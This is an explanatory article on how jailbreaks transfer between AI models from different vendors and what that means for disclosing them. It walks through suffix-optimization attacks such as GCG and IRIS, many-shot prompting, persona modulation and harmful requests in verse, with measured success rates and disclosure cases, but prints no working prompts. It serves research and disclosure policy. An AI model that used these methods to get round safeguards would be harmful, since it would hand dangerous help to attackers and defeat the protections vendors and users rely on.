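# How the Transfer of Jailbreaks Between AI Models Bears on Their Disclosure

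## Jailbreaks, transfer and the choices a finder faces

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a computer system. A jailbreak made for one model often works on others, including models from different companies. Researchers call this transfer. Everyone who discovers a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to publish, and transfer complicates that decision.

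Suppose a researcher has a prompt that defeats one company's model, and she suspects it works on three others. If she reports it to the first company, that company can repair its model, but the other three stay vulnerable. If she posts it online, all four companies learn of it at the same time as anyone who wants to misuse it. A similar case arose in early 2025, when David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on which Kuzsmar's jailbreak worked with almost identical wording, and seven for Liddle's. CERT/CC judged both jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their reach across so many services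 raised the risk.

The researcher in this example is the finder, the person or group that discovers a jailbreak and must decide what to do with it. The companies are vendors, which develop models and offer them to users. A jailbreak has to get past two layers of a vendor's safeguards. The first is safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The second is a set of classifiers that run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests or replies during the conversation. Vendors also monitor usage afterward for patterns of misuse. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary still gives the attacker little of use.

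The outer layer is one reason a jailbreak can succeed on one model and fail on another with similar training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies credits recent gains in robustness mainly to vendors' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, and much less to models getting smarter. His team had broken every model it tried, but this took from about 30 minutes to about five hours depending on the vendor. On a single model, it took five hours for requests in the narrow biological category that the vendor had worked hardest to protect and about ten minutes for requests outside it.

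### Universality, transfer and equivalence

People who report a jailbreak often call it "universal", which in the technical literature means that it works on many different harmful requests to the same model. Readers may instead take the word to mean that the jailbreak works on every model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Universality matters because a serious attack takes many steps, so a method that keeps producing accurate answers is much more useful to an attacker than a single harmful answer.

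A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. The source model is the one someone made the jailbreak on, and the target model is the other one they try it on. Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which the jailbreak obtains the forbidden help, according to a judge the researchers specify.

A jailbreak can be universal without transferring. In 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four leading models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a common pool, not from a single source model, so the test does not measure transfer directly. But it does show that a finder who has thoroughly broken one vendor's model cannot assume that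 the others are vulnerable too.

Equivalence means that another model gives the same help with no jailbreak at all. The clearest recent case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Three days after the release, the US government, having learned of the report, put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the end of the month. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, less capable ones such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it does not say how it prompted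 the other models, so an outside reader cannot confirm that all of them gave this help without a jailbreak.

In a case of equivalence, a jailbreak provides no capability gain, meaning that it lets an attacker do nothing beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks after the model's return, in which a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and the finding counts as informational. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating, which also grades capability gains. The baseline for such a score changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored as serious. The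 same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Confusing transfer with equivalence leads to bad decisions about disclosure. When a jailbreak transfers to three other vendors' models, each vendor has something to repair. But if those models are equivalent in the sense that they give the same help to anyone who asks, without a jailbreak, then warning their vendors about the jailbreak is of little use, and keeping it secret protects very little.

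In one sense of "transfer", the exact prompt that works on one model also works on another. In 2023, researchers showed this with automatically generated suffixes, which they carried from freely downloadable models to closed commercial ones. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports newer figures for attacks from a system trained against one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replayed these attacks unchanged on other companies' models, using a standard set of harmful requests called HarmBench. Going from one attempt per request to ten raised the attack success rate from 13.2% to 52.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 10.7% to 35.2% on GPT-5-mini and from 45.3% to 89.9% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strategies behind the successful attacks differed from model to model.

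In other cases only the technique carries over, and the attacker has to adapt it to each model. Financial Express' *Can AI hack AI?* describes a study in *Nature Communications* in which four reasoning models held conversations with nine target models and changed their approach as they went. The overall success rate was 97.14%. The study used different models and conditions from *CoFiBreak*, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much adaptation adds. If a finder pastes her prompt into a second company's model and gets a refusal, she has learned that the wording fails there, but a patient attacker using the same idea may still succeed.

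### What the finder can do

She has roughly six options, and some of them combine.

- Say nothing. Nothing leaks from her, but no vendor repairs anything either, and the flaw remains open to rediscovery, its independent discovery by someone else, possibly an attacker. This is a realistic worry. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the jailbreaks that worked used building blocks that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching.
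- Tell one vendor, normally the maker of the source model. She might do so through a bug bounty, a programme in which a vendor pays for reports of flaws under its own conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that the confidentiality terms of such programmes can leave it unclear whether she may then alert anyone else. A report may also go nowhere: Barton-Cooper sent one about a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.
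- Tell all affected vendors herself. For this she has to know which vendors are affected and find someone at each who will read the report.
- Go through an intermediary, a third party that receives a report and passes it to the affected vendors. CERT/CC played this part in 2025. Another intermediary, 0DIN (2026), has a public record of one low-severity jailbreak that names 18 models from seven vendors. The record gives July 2025 as the date of disclosure and April 2026 as the date of publication.
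- Publish in part: the existence of the jailbreak, its general idea and the measured results, without the prompts.
- Publish in full, prompts included, so that anyone can reproduce the attack.

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023) combined two of these. The researchers informed the organisations whose models they had attacked, then published the main features of the method but withheld the specific prompts and the details of how they made them. They wanted other researchers to know what kind of weakness existed without making the attack easy to copy.

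The argument for more openness is that people cannot defend against what they have not seen. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) states in its ethics statement the belief that open sharing advances safety research and pushes developers to strengthen their defences, but gives no evidence that the benefit exceeds the harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the open release of powerful jailbreaks in particular, since attackers could use one to collect dangerous information before any vendor had blocked it.

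### What software security does, and where jailbreaks differ

Software security has faced this dilemma for decades and usually handles it through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or an agreed date. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the practice as about thirty years old and now required by regulators in several fields, including medical devices. The agreed period of confidentiality is called the embargo. It gives defenders a head start, and because it ends, a vendor cannot keep the report secret indefinitely. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which the finder could still share the flaw privately with other affected parties.

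The 2025 case followed this pattern, though some vendors got less notice than others. According to CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) records, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were notified on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. Publication followed on 25 April, so vendors had between 17 and 50 days to prepare. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and altered their services, but its vendor list includes a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek thanked the reporter but classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its architecture. It appears on the list as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same document includes its service among those on which that jailbreak worked.

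A software vendor would find it harder to be so vague, because an ordinary bug is a specific error in code, and correcting it stops the attack that relied on it. A fix for a jailbreak is statistical. Cattell and colleagues point out that a repair may mean retraining the model, and that a model has no clean line between an exploited and an unexploited state. After the Amazon report, Anthropic made a strong but incomplete fix by training a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests.

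Small failure rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, rates safeguards by the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%, over fifty attempts. Real attempts are not independent (an attack that fails once will often fail again, and the vendor may close the account), so this is only an illustration. Still, "wait until the vendor has fixed it" is a hard rule to apply to a jailbreak, because somebody has to decide what block rate counts as fixed. The finder may also be unable to check whether a fix works, because vendors change their hosted models without a visible version number. For an open-weight model,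 one whose parameters anyone can download, a fix never reaches the copies already downloaded.

Jailbreaks also differ from bugs in what the affected products share. A software flaw that affects many companies is usually in a component they have all built into their products, such as the logging library behind Log4Shell. The component's maintainers can write one repair for everybody, and a company can search its inventory to learn whether it is exposed. Products from different vendors share no such component with a jailbreak, unless they run on the same underlying model. Someone therefore has to test each model to learn whether the jailbreak works on it, and each vendor has to build and check its own repair.

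Vendors, however, can use the same warning. A vendor that receives a working jailbreak can try it on its own model and train its classifiers on it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Transfer also helps attackers. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of image-generating models, reports attack success rates above 50% on a model that was not used to make the prompts. An attacker can therefore practise on a weak or easily accessible model and use the results against a better-protected one, and one developer's spending on safety does not protect a competitor's users. Each additional model on which a jailbreak works adds people an attacker could harm and a vendor that could act on a warning, but each additional recipient of that warning could also leak the details. The researcher with one prompt and three suspected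 targets has to judge whether telling more people would help defenders more than it would help the attackers who may eventually hear of it.

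## Do optimized suffixes carry over from open to closed models?

An optimized suffix is a string of text, often gibberish, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a harmful request. The attacker runs the search on an open-weight model and then tries the suffix on a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through a chat page or a programming interface (API).

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Once a language model has begun its answer agreeably, it usually goes on to help, so GCG scores each candidate suffix by how probable it makes an agreeable opening. The program uses the model's gradients, which measure how the score would change with a small change in the input, to find promising replacements for individual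 words or fragments of words. It tries a batch of these, keeps the best one and repeats this several hundred times. To get a suffix that works widely, the researchers added up the scores over many harmful requests and more than one model.

Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, so nobody outside the vendor can run this search on a closed model. But if suffixes transfer, an attacker can do all the preparation on a downloaded model, where the closed model's vendor cannot monitor it, and send nothing to the vendor's product until the suffix is finished. A finder who publishes a suffix for an open model may therefore be publishing an attack on commercial products she has never tested. How likely this is depends heavily on the closed model.

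### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes. They optimized two of them on a pair of small open-weight models, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and the third on those two plus two Guanaco models. Each search used 25 harmful requests. The researchers then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests, with these attack success rates on closed models:

| Closed target | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Several suffixes tried |
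|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker works through the three suffixes and a longer one that joins them together, and counts a success if any of the four works. This nearly doubled the rate on GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. On Claude 2 it made almost no difference: 2.1% of 388 requests is about eight. (The running text of the paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4, which is higher than its own table.)

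The success rates are not fully comparable across models. For PaLM 2, the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the GPT and Claude models gave one fixed answer per prompt. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any suffix, so the attack added about 39 percentage points to reach 46.9%. GPT-3.5 was probably an unusually easy target, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

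Claude 2's low rate for the automatic attack also did not mean that a determined person would fail. Zou and colleagues got it to comply in one example by preparing the conversation by hand before using the suffix. They also noticed what looked like a content filter on Claude's chat page that the API lacked, so results could depend on how the attacker reached the model.

These rates are for models that had no specific defence against the attack. The researchers sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected the printed examples to stop working soon.

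### Are the suffixes universal at all?

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used 13 open-weight models to test whether a suffix made on one model would work on most others, as the 2023 results had led many people to believe. They ran GCG on the same groups of source models as the 2023 paper and made three suffixes for each group. They measured how much each suffix changed the success rate, so that requests a model would have answered anyway did not count in the attack's favour. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to find them, which should have made success easier.

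Even so, the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B did not work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa. When the researchers optimized three suffixes on both Llama 2 models together, two of them failed to get any harmful answers even from those models.

The models that resisted had all been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimization. Other models had only learned to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. Several of these refused plain harmful requests about as often as the resistant models did, but quickly complied once the researchers added a suffix. A finder therefore cannot judge how exposed a model is from how often it refuses harmful requests that have no suffix.

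Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to one closed model, GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to another, GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have patched the models against these attacks without announcing it, and outsiders do not know what filters or hidden instructions surround a commercial model. They claimed that most runs of GCG fail to find a suffix that transfers well, and that a suffix from one group of source models does not work on most other models. They did not claim that transferable suffixes do not exist.

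*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers made 50 suffixes on a source model, each for a single harmful request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open-weight models. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes worked broadly, but those few worked very well. On Mistral v0.2, transferred suffixes succeeded 22% of the time when each was used only on the request it was made for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 82% of all requests. On Vicuna, the two rates were 50% and 94%. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 improved but stayed fairly low.

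The two studies differ mostly in what they count. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, which is the right measure of what a typical suffix will do. Huang and colleagues picked the best of 50 after seeing how each did on the target. A patient attacker can do the same, since she needs only one good run and the failures mainly use computing time. But the picking is harder to hide on a closed product, because trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests means sending 2,500 harmful prompts to a vendor that may be watching for such activity.

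### Stronger searches, same closed targets

Huang and colleagues then changed the search's objective. Earlier work had found that a pattern in a model's internal activity, called the refusal direction, accompanies refusals. Their method, IRIS, penalises that pattern during the search, which favours suffixes that suppress refusal as well as prompt an agreeable opening. All the attacks they tested on closed models were developed on Llama 3.

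With a single suffix, IRIS succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86% to GPT-4o-mini and 76% to GPT-4o. For reasoning models, Huang and colleagues report 54% on o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. A workshop version, Huang et al. (2024), *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, already gave the GPT and o1 results, so those five tests date from 2024. The headline rates include no Claude or Gemini model.

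These are by far the highest rates in this group of studies on OpenAI models after GPT-3.5. IRIS is an objective that an attacker can plug into different searches. The 76% on GPT-4o came from combining it with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves text which still reads as meaningful language. AutoDAN alone already reached 56%. Adding IRIS to GCG, the search that produces gibberish, raised the rate on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%. IRIS therefore added about 20 points in both cases, but most of the success on GPT-4o came from the readable text. The test also used only 50 requests, so a measured 76% is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 86%.

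*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the search in a different way and got much less transfer. Its method first discourages the model from returning to a refusal after an agreeable opening, then from producing text that looks harmful but contains no real help. It had 100% success on the models it could access directly, Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers then optimized one suffix on Vicuna 7B and sent it unchanged to four closed models. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash.

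Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, found a similar gap. They argued that GCG transfers badly because it forces the source model to begin its reply with exact wording that other models would phrase or format differently. With Llama 3 8B as the source, relaxing this requirement raised the average success rate over seven target models from 18.4% to 50.3%. Most of that gain came from weakly defended targets. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 72.2%, while GPT-4 rose from 5.8% to 13.5%. With Llama 2 7B as the source, the improved method succeeded 80.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.7% on GPT-4.

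Several of these teams also ran plain GCG as a baseline, which makes it possible to follow one method across different dates and judges:

| Study | Source model | How the study judged success | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B | Any reasonable attempt to comply | 34.3% | 34.5% (March 2023 version) |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 | Llama Guard 2, a classifier | 20% | 0% |
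| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | HarmBench classifier | 46.8% | 5.8% (November 2023 version) |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench classifier | 57.3% | 6.7% (November 2023 version) |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Phrase check, then GPT-4 Turbo, then people | 30% | 0% (GPT-4 Turbo) |

GPT-3.5 stayed vulnerable in every study. On GPT-4, GCG worked about a third of the time in 2023 and hardly at all afterwards. The choice of source model cannot fully explain this drop, because Xu and colleagues also used a Vicuna model and had no success on GPT-4. Their stricter judging may explain part of it. OpenAI, which saw the 2023 results before anyone else, may also have trained later versions against this kind of text, but these studies cannot show whether the drop came from a deliberate fix or from generally better training.

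The practical lesson for a finder reading such papers is to check which closed models a claim of transfer is based on. GPT-3.5 is the easiest closed target in every row where the two GPT models differ by more than a fraction of a point. A paper can truthfully report an 82% success rate on a commercial model even when its attack fails more than nine times in ten on the other three tested.

### Closed models from 2025

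*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest closed models covered here. The researchers optimized attacks on one open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B, and transferred them to models from many developers without adapting them to each. The average success rate was lower on the closed models, at 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% for GPT-4.1 and 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, than on the open-weight models in the same comparison, which ranged from 41.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.6% for Qwen3.5 9B.

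These figures and those of Xu and colleagues don't show that Gemini became weaker between version 2 Flash (4%) and version 2.5 Pro (36.2%), because the two studies used different attacks, requests and judges. JailBound's attacks are whole prompts, not suffixes. The researchers trained a language model on about 100,000 examples of jailbreaks to draft each prompt, then used the gradient search to improve it. Before any optimization, the drafts succeeded between 15.7% and 39.6% of the time on open-weight models of six to nine billion parameters, so some of the success on closed models may come from the drafts and not from the search.

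JailBound searches over continuous numbers inside the source model, and the researchers then convert the result back into text. In a separate check, this conversion lowered the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%. The transfer results come from the converted text, which an attacker could type and send.

Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the search. One looked for the attacks that scored highest on the source model, and the other for attacks at points where a small change would alter the model's behaviour. The high-scoring attacks did better on the source and worse on every transfer target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the high-scoring attacks succeeded 16.1% of the time and the other attacks 25.5%. Zou and colleagues reported a related result in 2023. Running their search for longer kept improving the suffix on the source models but eventually made it less effective on other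 models. A finder's near-perfect results with a suffix on an open-weight model are therefore not a sign that it will transfer.

Wu and colleagues do not attribute the closed models' better results to a single cause. The vendor's filters, the model's size and its safety training could all contribute, and the experiment does not separate them. The cause affects how far the results generalise. If the model itself resists the attack, every product built on it should too, but if an outer filter blocks the attack, the same model could be vulnerable wherever the vendor offers it without that filter.

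### What a suffix found today implies for current flagships

None of the results above comes from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or a later flagship, so we can only extrapolate from older models to judge whether a new suffix made on an open-weight model would work on the leading closed ones. The nearest models tested are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attacks on those were not pure suffixes. For gibberish suffixes, the latest closed targets with published success rates here are GPT-4o, at 22% with IRIS, and Gemini 2 Flash, at 4% with TAO-Attack.

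There are decent reasons to expect low transfer rates. Plain GCG lost most of its effect on GPT-4 within a few versions, and better search methods recovered only part of it. Vendors have since put more work into separate classifiers, which a search on an open-weight model never encounters. That search optimizes the suffix to defeat the source model's refusals, so the suffix would get past another company's classifier only by luck. Zou and colleagues were sceptical of such classifiers because researchers had broken every comparable image detector by attacking the detector and the model together. But a joint attack requires probing the detector, so the attacker would have to work on the closed product itself, where the vendor can see what she is doing.

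Most of the figures above are for one attempt per request, and repeated attempts can raise even a low success rate. When Huang and colleagues allowed 50 suffixes instead of one on the HarmBench requests, success rose from 73% to 85% on GPT-4o-mini and from 43% to 71% on o1-mini. Repeated attempts also accounted for most of the success of the *CoFiBreak* attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Those attacks were also made with a small open-weight model, but they were not suffixes from a gradient search. On Claude 2, however, extra suffixes barely helped.

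The amount of harm that a given success rate represents is also uncertain. Meade and colleagues cut each answer off after 64 tokens (about 50 words) and checked only whether it was harmful, not whether it was relevant or useful. Xu and colleagues required a real answer with substantive content, and people confirmed the result. A "success" in one study could count as a failure in the other, and neither study measured whether an attacker could use the output to complete a dangerous project.

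The finder should therefore treat each flagship as untested until someone tests it. She should not announce that her suffix "breaks closed models" just because it worked on GPT-3.5, or assume that the other vendors have nothing to fix just because one flagship refused it. If she does test a flagship, she should report the exact model version and date, the number of suffixes she tried, how she judged the answers, and whether she used the API or the chat product, because the result is not useful to others without these details. The closed vendors can learn more from the same suffix than she can, because they can run it with their filters on and off to find out which layer stopped it. They should also rerun the search and try the other suffixes it produces, since one suffix's failure is weak evidence about the next. Yang and colleagues ran GCG three times on Llama 3, and the results on GPT-3.5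 Turbo averaged 46.8% with a standard deviation of 17.9 points.

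## Do many-shot, persona and other plain-language attacks carry over across vendors?

Plain-language attacks are jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. Some use long lists of examples or invented characters, some put a harmful request into verse, and others approach a forbidden subject gradually over a conversation. They have worked on closed models where optimized suffixes mostly failed, but their success rates range from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

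The difference probably arises because a search fits a suffix to the source model's own parameters, whereas a plain-language attack relies on abilities that all capable models share, such as learning from examples in the prompt, keeping to a role, and understanding a request however it is phrased. Customers pay for these abilities, so a vendor cannot simply remove them. But a vendor can read and understand such an attack, then train the model or a classifier to recognise it. A new plain-language attack is therefore likely to work on many vendors' models at first, then fail on those whose vendors have worked to stop it.

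*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, gives some support to the idea of shared habits. Its researchers developed attacks on four models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, and tried them on three open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time, which the researchers attribute to models' habit of continuing from an agreeable opening. GCG exploits the same habit, but its suffixes often fail to transfer, so a shared weakness evidently helps only if the text that triggers it also works on the other model.

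### Many-shot prompting

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that became practical when vendors enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 the window held about one long essay, and by April 2024 some models' windows held several novels. The attacker fills the space with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. The model still refuses after a handful of examples, but after hundreds it tends to answer.

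In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Anil, Durmus and colleagues compared five models from four developers: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five adopt the harmful behaviour. The examples came from a model without safety training, so they were not tailored to a particular target. The researchers left out Google's models because these did not provide the probabilities needed for the measurement.

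That comparison used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. It shows that models from four developers would take on a bad character, but not that all of them would explain how to build a weapon. For requests about violence, deception and regulated goods, the researchers give results for Claude 2.0. Five examples had no effect on it, while 256 worked consistently.

The success of the attack grew with the number of examples according to a power law. If P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, then on average

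−log P = C·n⁻ᵅ + K

where C sets the starting point, α sets how fast the model picks up the pattern, and K is a floor. Take invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The probability of a harmful answer is then about 3% with five examples, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. This is why an attack can look harmless in a short test and work reliably in a long one.

The models learned harmless tasks from examples along the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack uses their ordinary learning ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples. Standard safety training changed the starting point but did not reduce α, so an attacker could make up for it with a longer prompt. Training the model specifically to refuse many-shot prompts also only delayed the jailbreak. Anthropic had more success classifying and modifying prompts before the model received them, which in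 one case lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

The basic attack required API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

Later studies confirmed the mechanism, but did not always find that success rose steadily with more examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested an improved version of the attack on five open-weight models and got success rates above 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples, but adding more examples did not always help. The paper suggests this is because models of this size make poorer use of long inputs and because some had received safety training against long-context attacks since the original study. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) used the models' readiness to learn from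 examples as a defence. Adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attack's success on both open-weight models and models reached through an API. A defence that relies on the same shared ability as the attack may also transfer across vendors.

### Personas

Persona modulation steers a model into playing a character who would agree to a harmful request. In 2023, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* automated this by having GPT-4 write the prompts. The researchers generated 15 prompts for each of 43 harmful categories and collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 answers per model. They then sent the same prompts to Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B.

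| Model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

(One passage in the paper swaps the Claude and Vicuna rates, but its abstract agrees with its table.)

Claude 2 is the most informative case because it had resisted almost all of that year's suffix attacks but was more vulnerable than GPT-4 to the persona attack, which the researchers had developed on GPT-4. They concluded that Claude 2 was not especially robust, and that the suffixes had probably failed because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, was a poor source model for attacking it. A vendor that relied on the suffix results would have badly underestimated its exposure to persona attacks.

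The two studies measured different things, though. Some of the persona study's questions were harmless, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, and the answer became harmful only because the character was a bigot. The highest rates were for xenophobia (96.3%), disinformation campaigns (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%). The mild questions therefore partly explain the low rates without a persona, and Claude 2's 61% rate with one does not show how often it would have given dangerous technical help. The automatic judge also missed about a third of the harmful answers, so the true rates of harmful answers were probably higher.

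Two studies from 2025 found that personas still transferred between models. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* evolved prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to other models. A prompt from GPT-4o-mini cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5 14B, and the prompts also reduced refusals on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. Fewer refusals are weaker evidence than a high attack success rate, because a model that doesn't refuse may still not give useful help. *GUARD* saved role-play scenarios made for one model and replayed them on others, and success stayed around 75% on models based on Llama. The success rate of PAIR, an older method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another, dropped to 27.8% when its prompts were moved to GPT-3.5.

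### Harmful requests in verse

The widest comparison of vendors comes from Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They tested 25 models from nine vendors, using default safety settings and one message per attempt, and did not adapt the text to any model.

The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction about weapons, hacking, manipulation or loss of control over AI. These succeeded 62% of the time on average. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse. The original prose prompts succeeded 8.1% of the time on average, and the verse versions 43.1%.

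| Vendor | Benchmark in prose | Benchmark in verse | Handwritten poems, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 85–95% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 80–95% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 75–100% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 70–90% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 35–45% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 0–65% |
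| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 10–45% |

Verse raised the average attack success rate for every vendor, but the increase was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek and three for Anthropic. On one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, verse worked less often than prose.

Whether a model's parameters were public did not predict whether the attack worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, answered all 20 handwritten poems and 66.7% of the benchmark prompts put into verse. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered 50% of the poems but only 8.9% of the benchmark prompts. Bisconti and colleagues concluded that a model's vendor predicted its vulnerability better than its size or capability did.

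They also observed that smaller models tended to refuse more often and suggested that these models might not understand what a poem was asking for. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families fit this pattern in the handwritten test, but gpt-oss-20b answered more poems than the larger gpt-oss-120b. If the explanation is right, some of the apparent safety of small models comes from not understanding the request.

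With only 20 handwritten poems, the results for any single model are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45% means nine poems out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 66%. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the verse. The judges counted an answer as unsafe if it engaged willingly with a harmful request, even if it gave no usable instructions. These choices could shift the rates, but they can hardly explain a gap between 5% and 72%.

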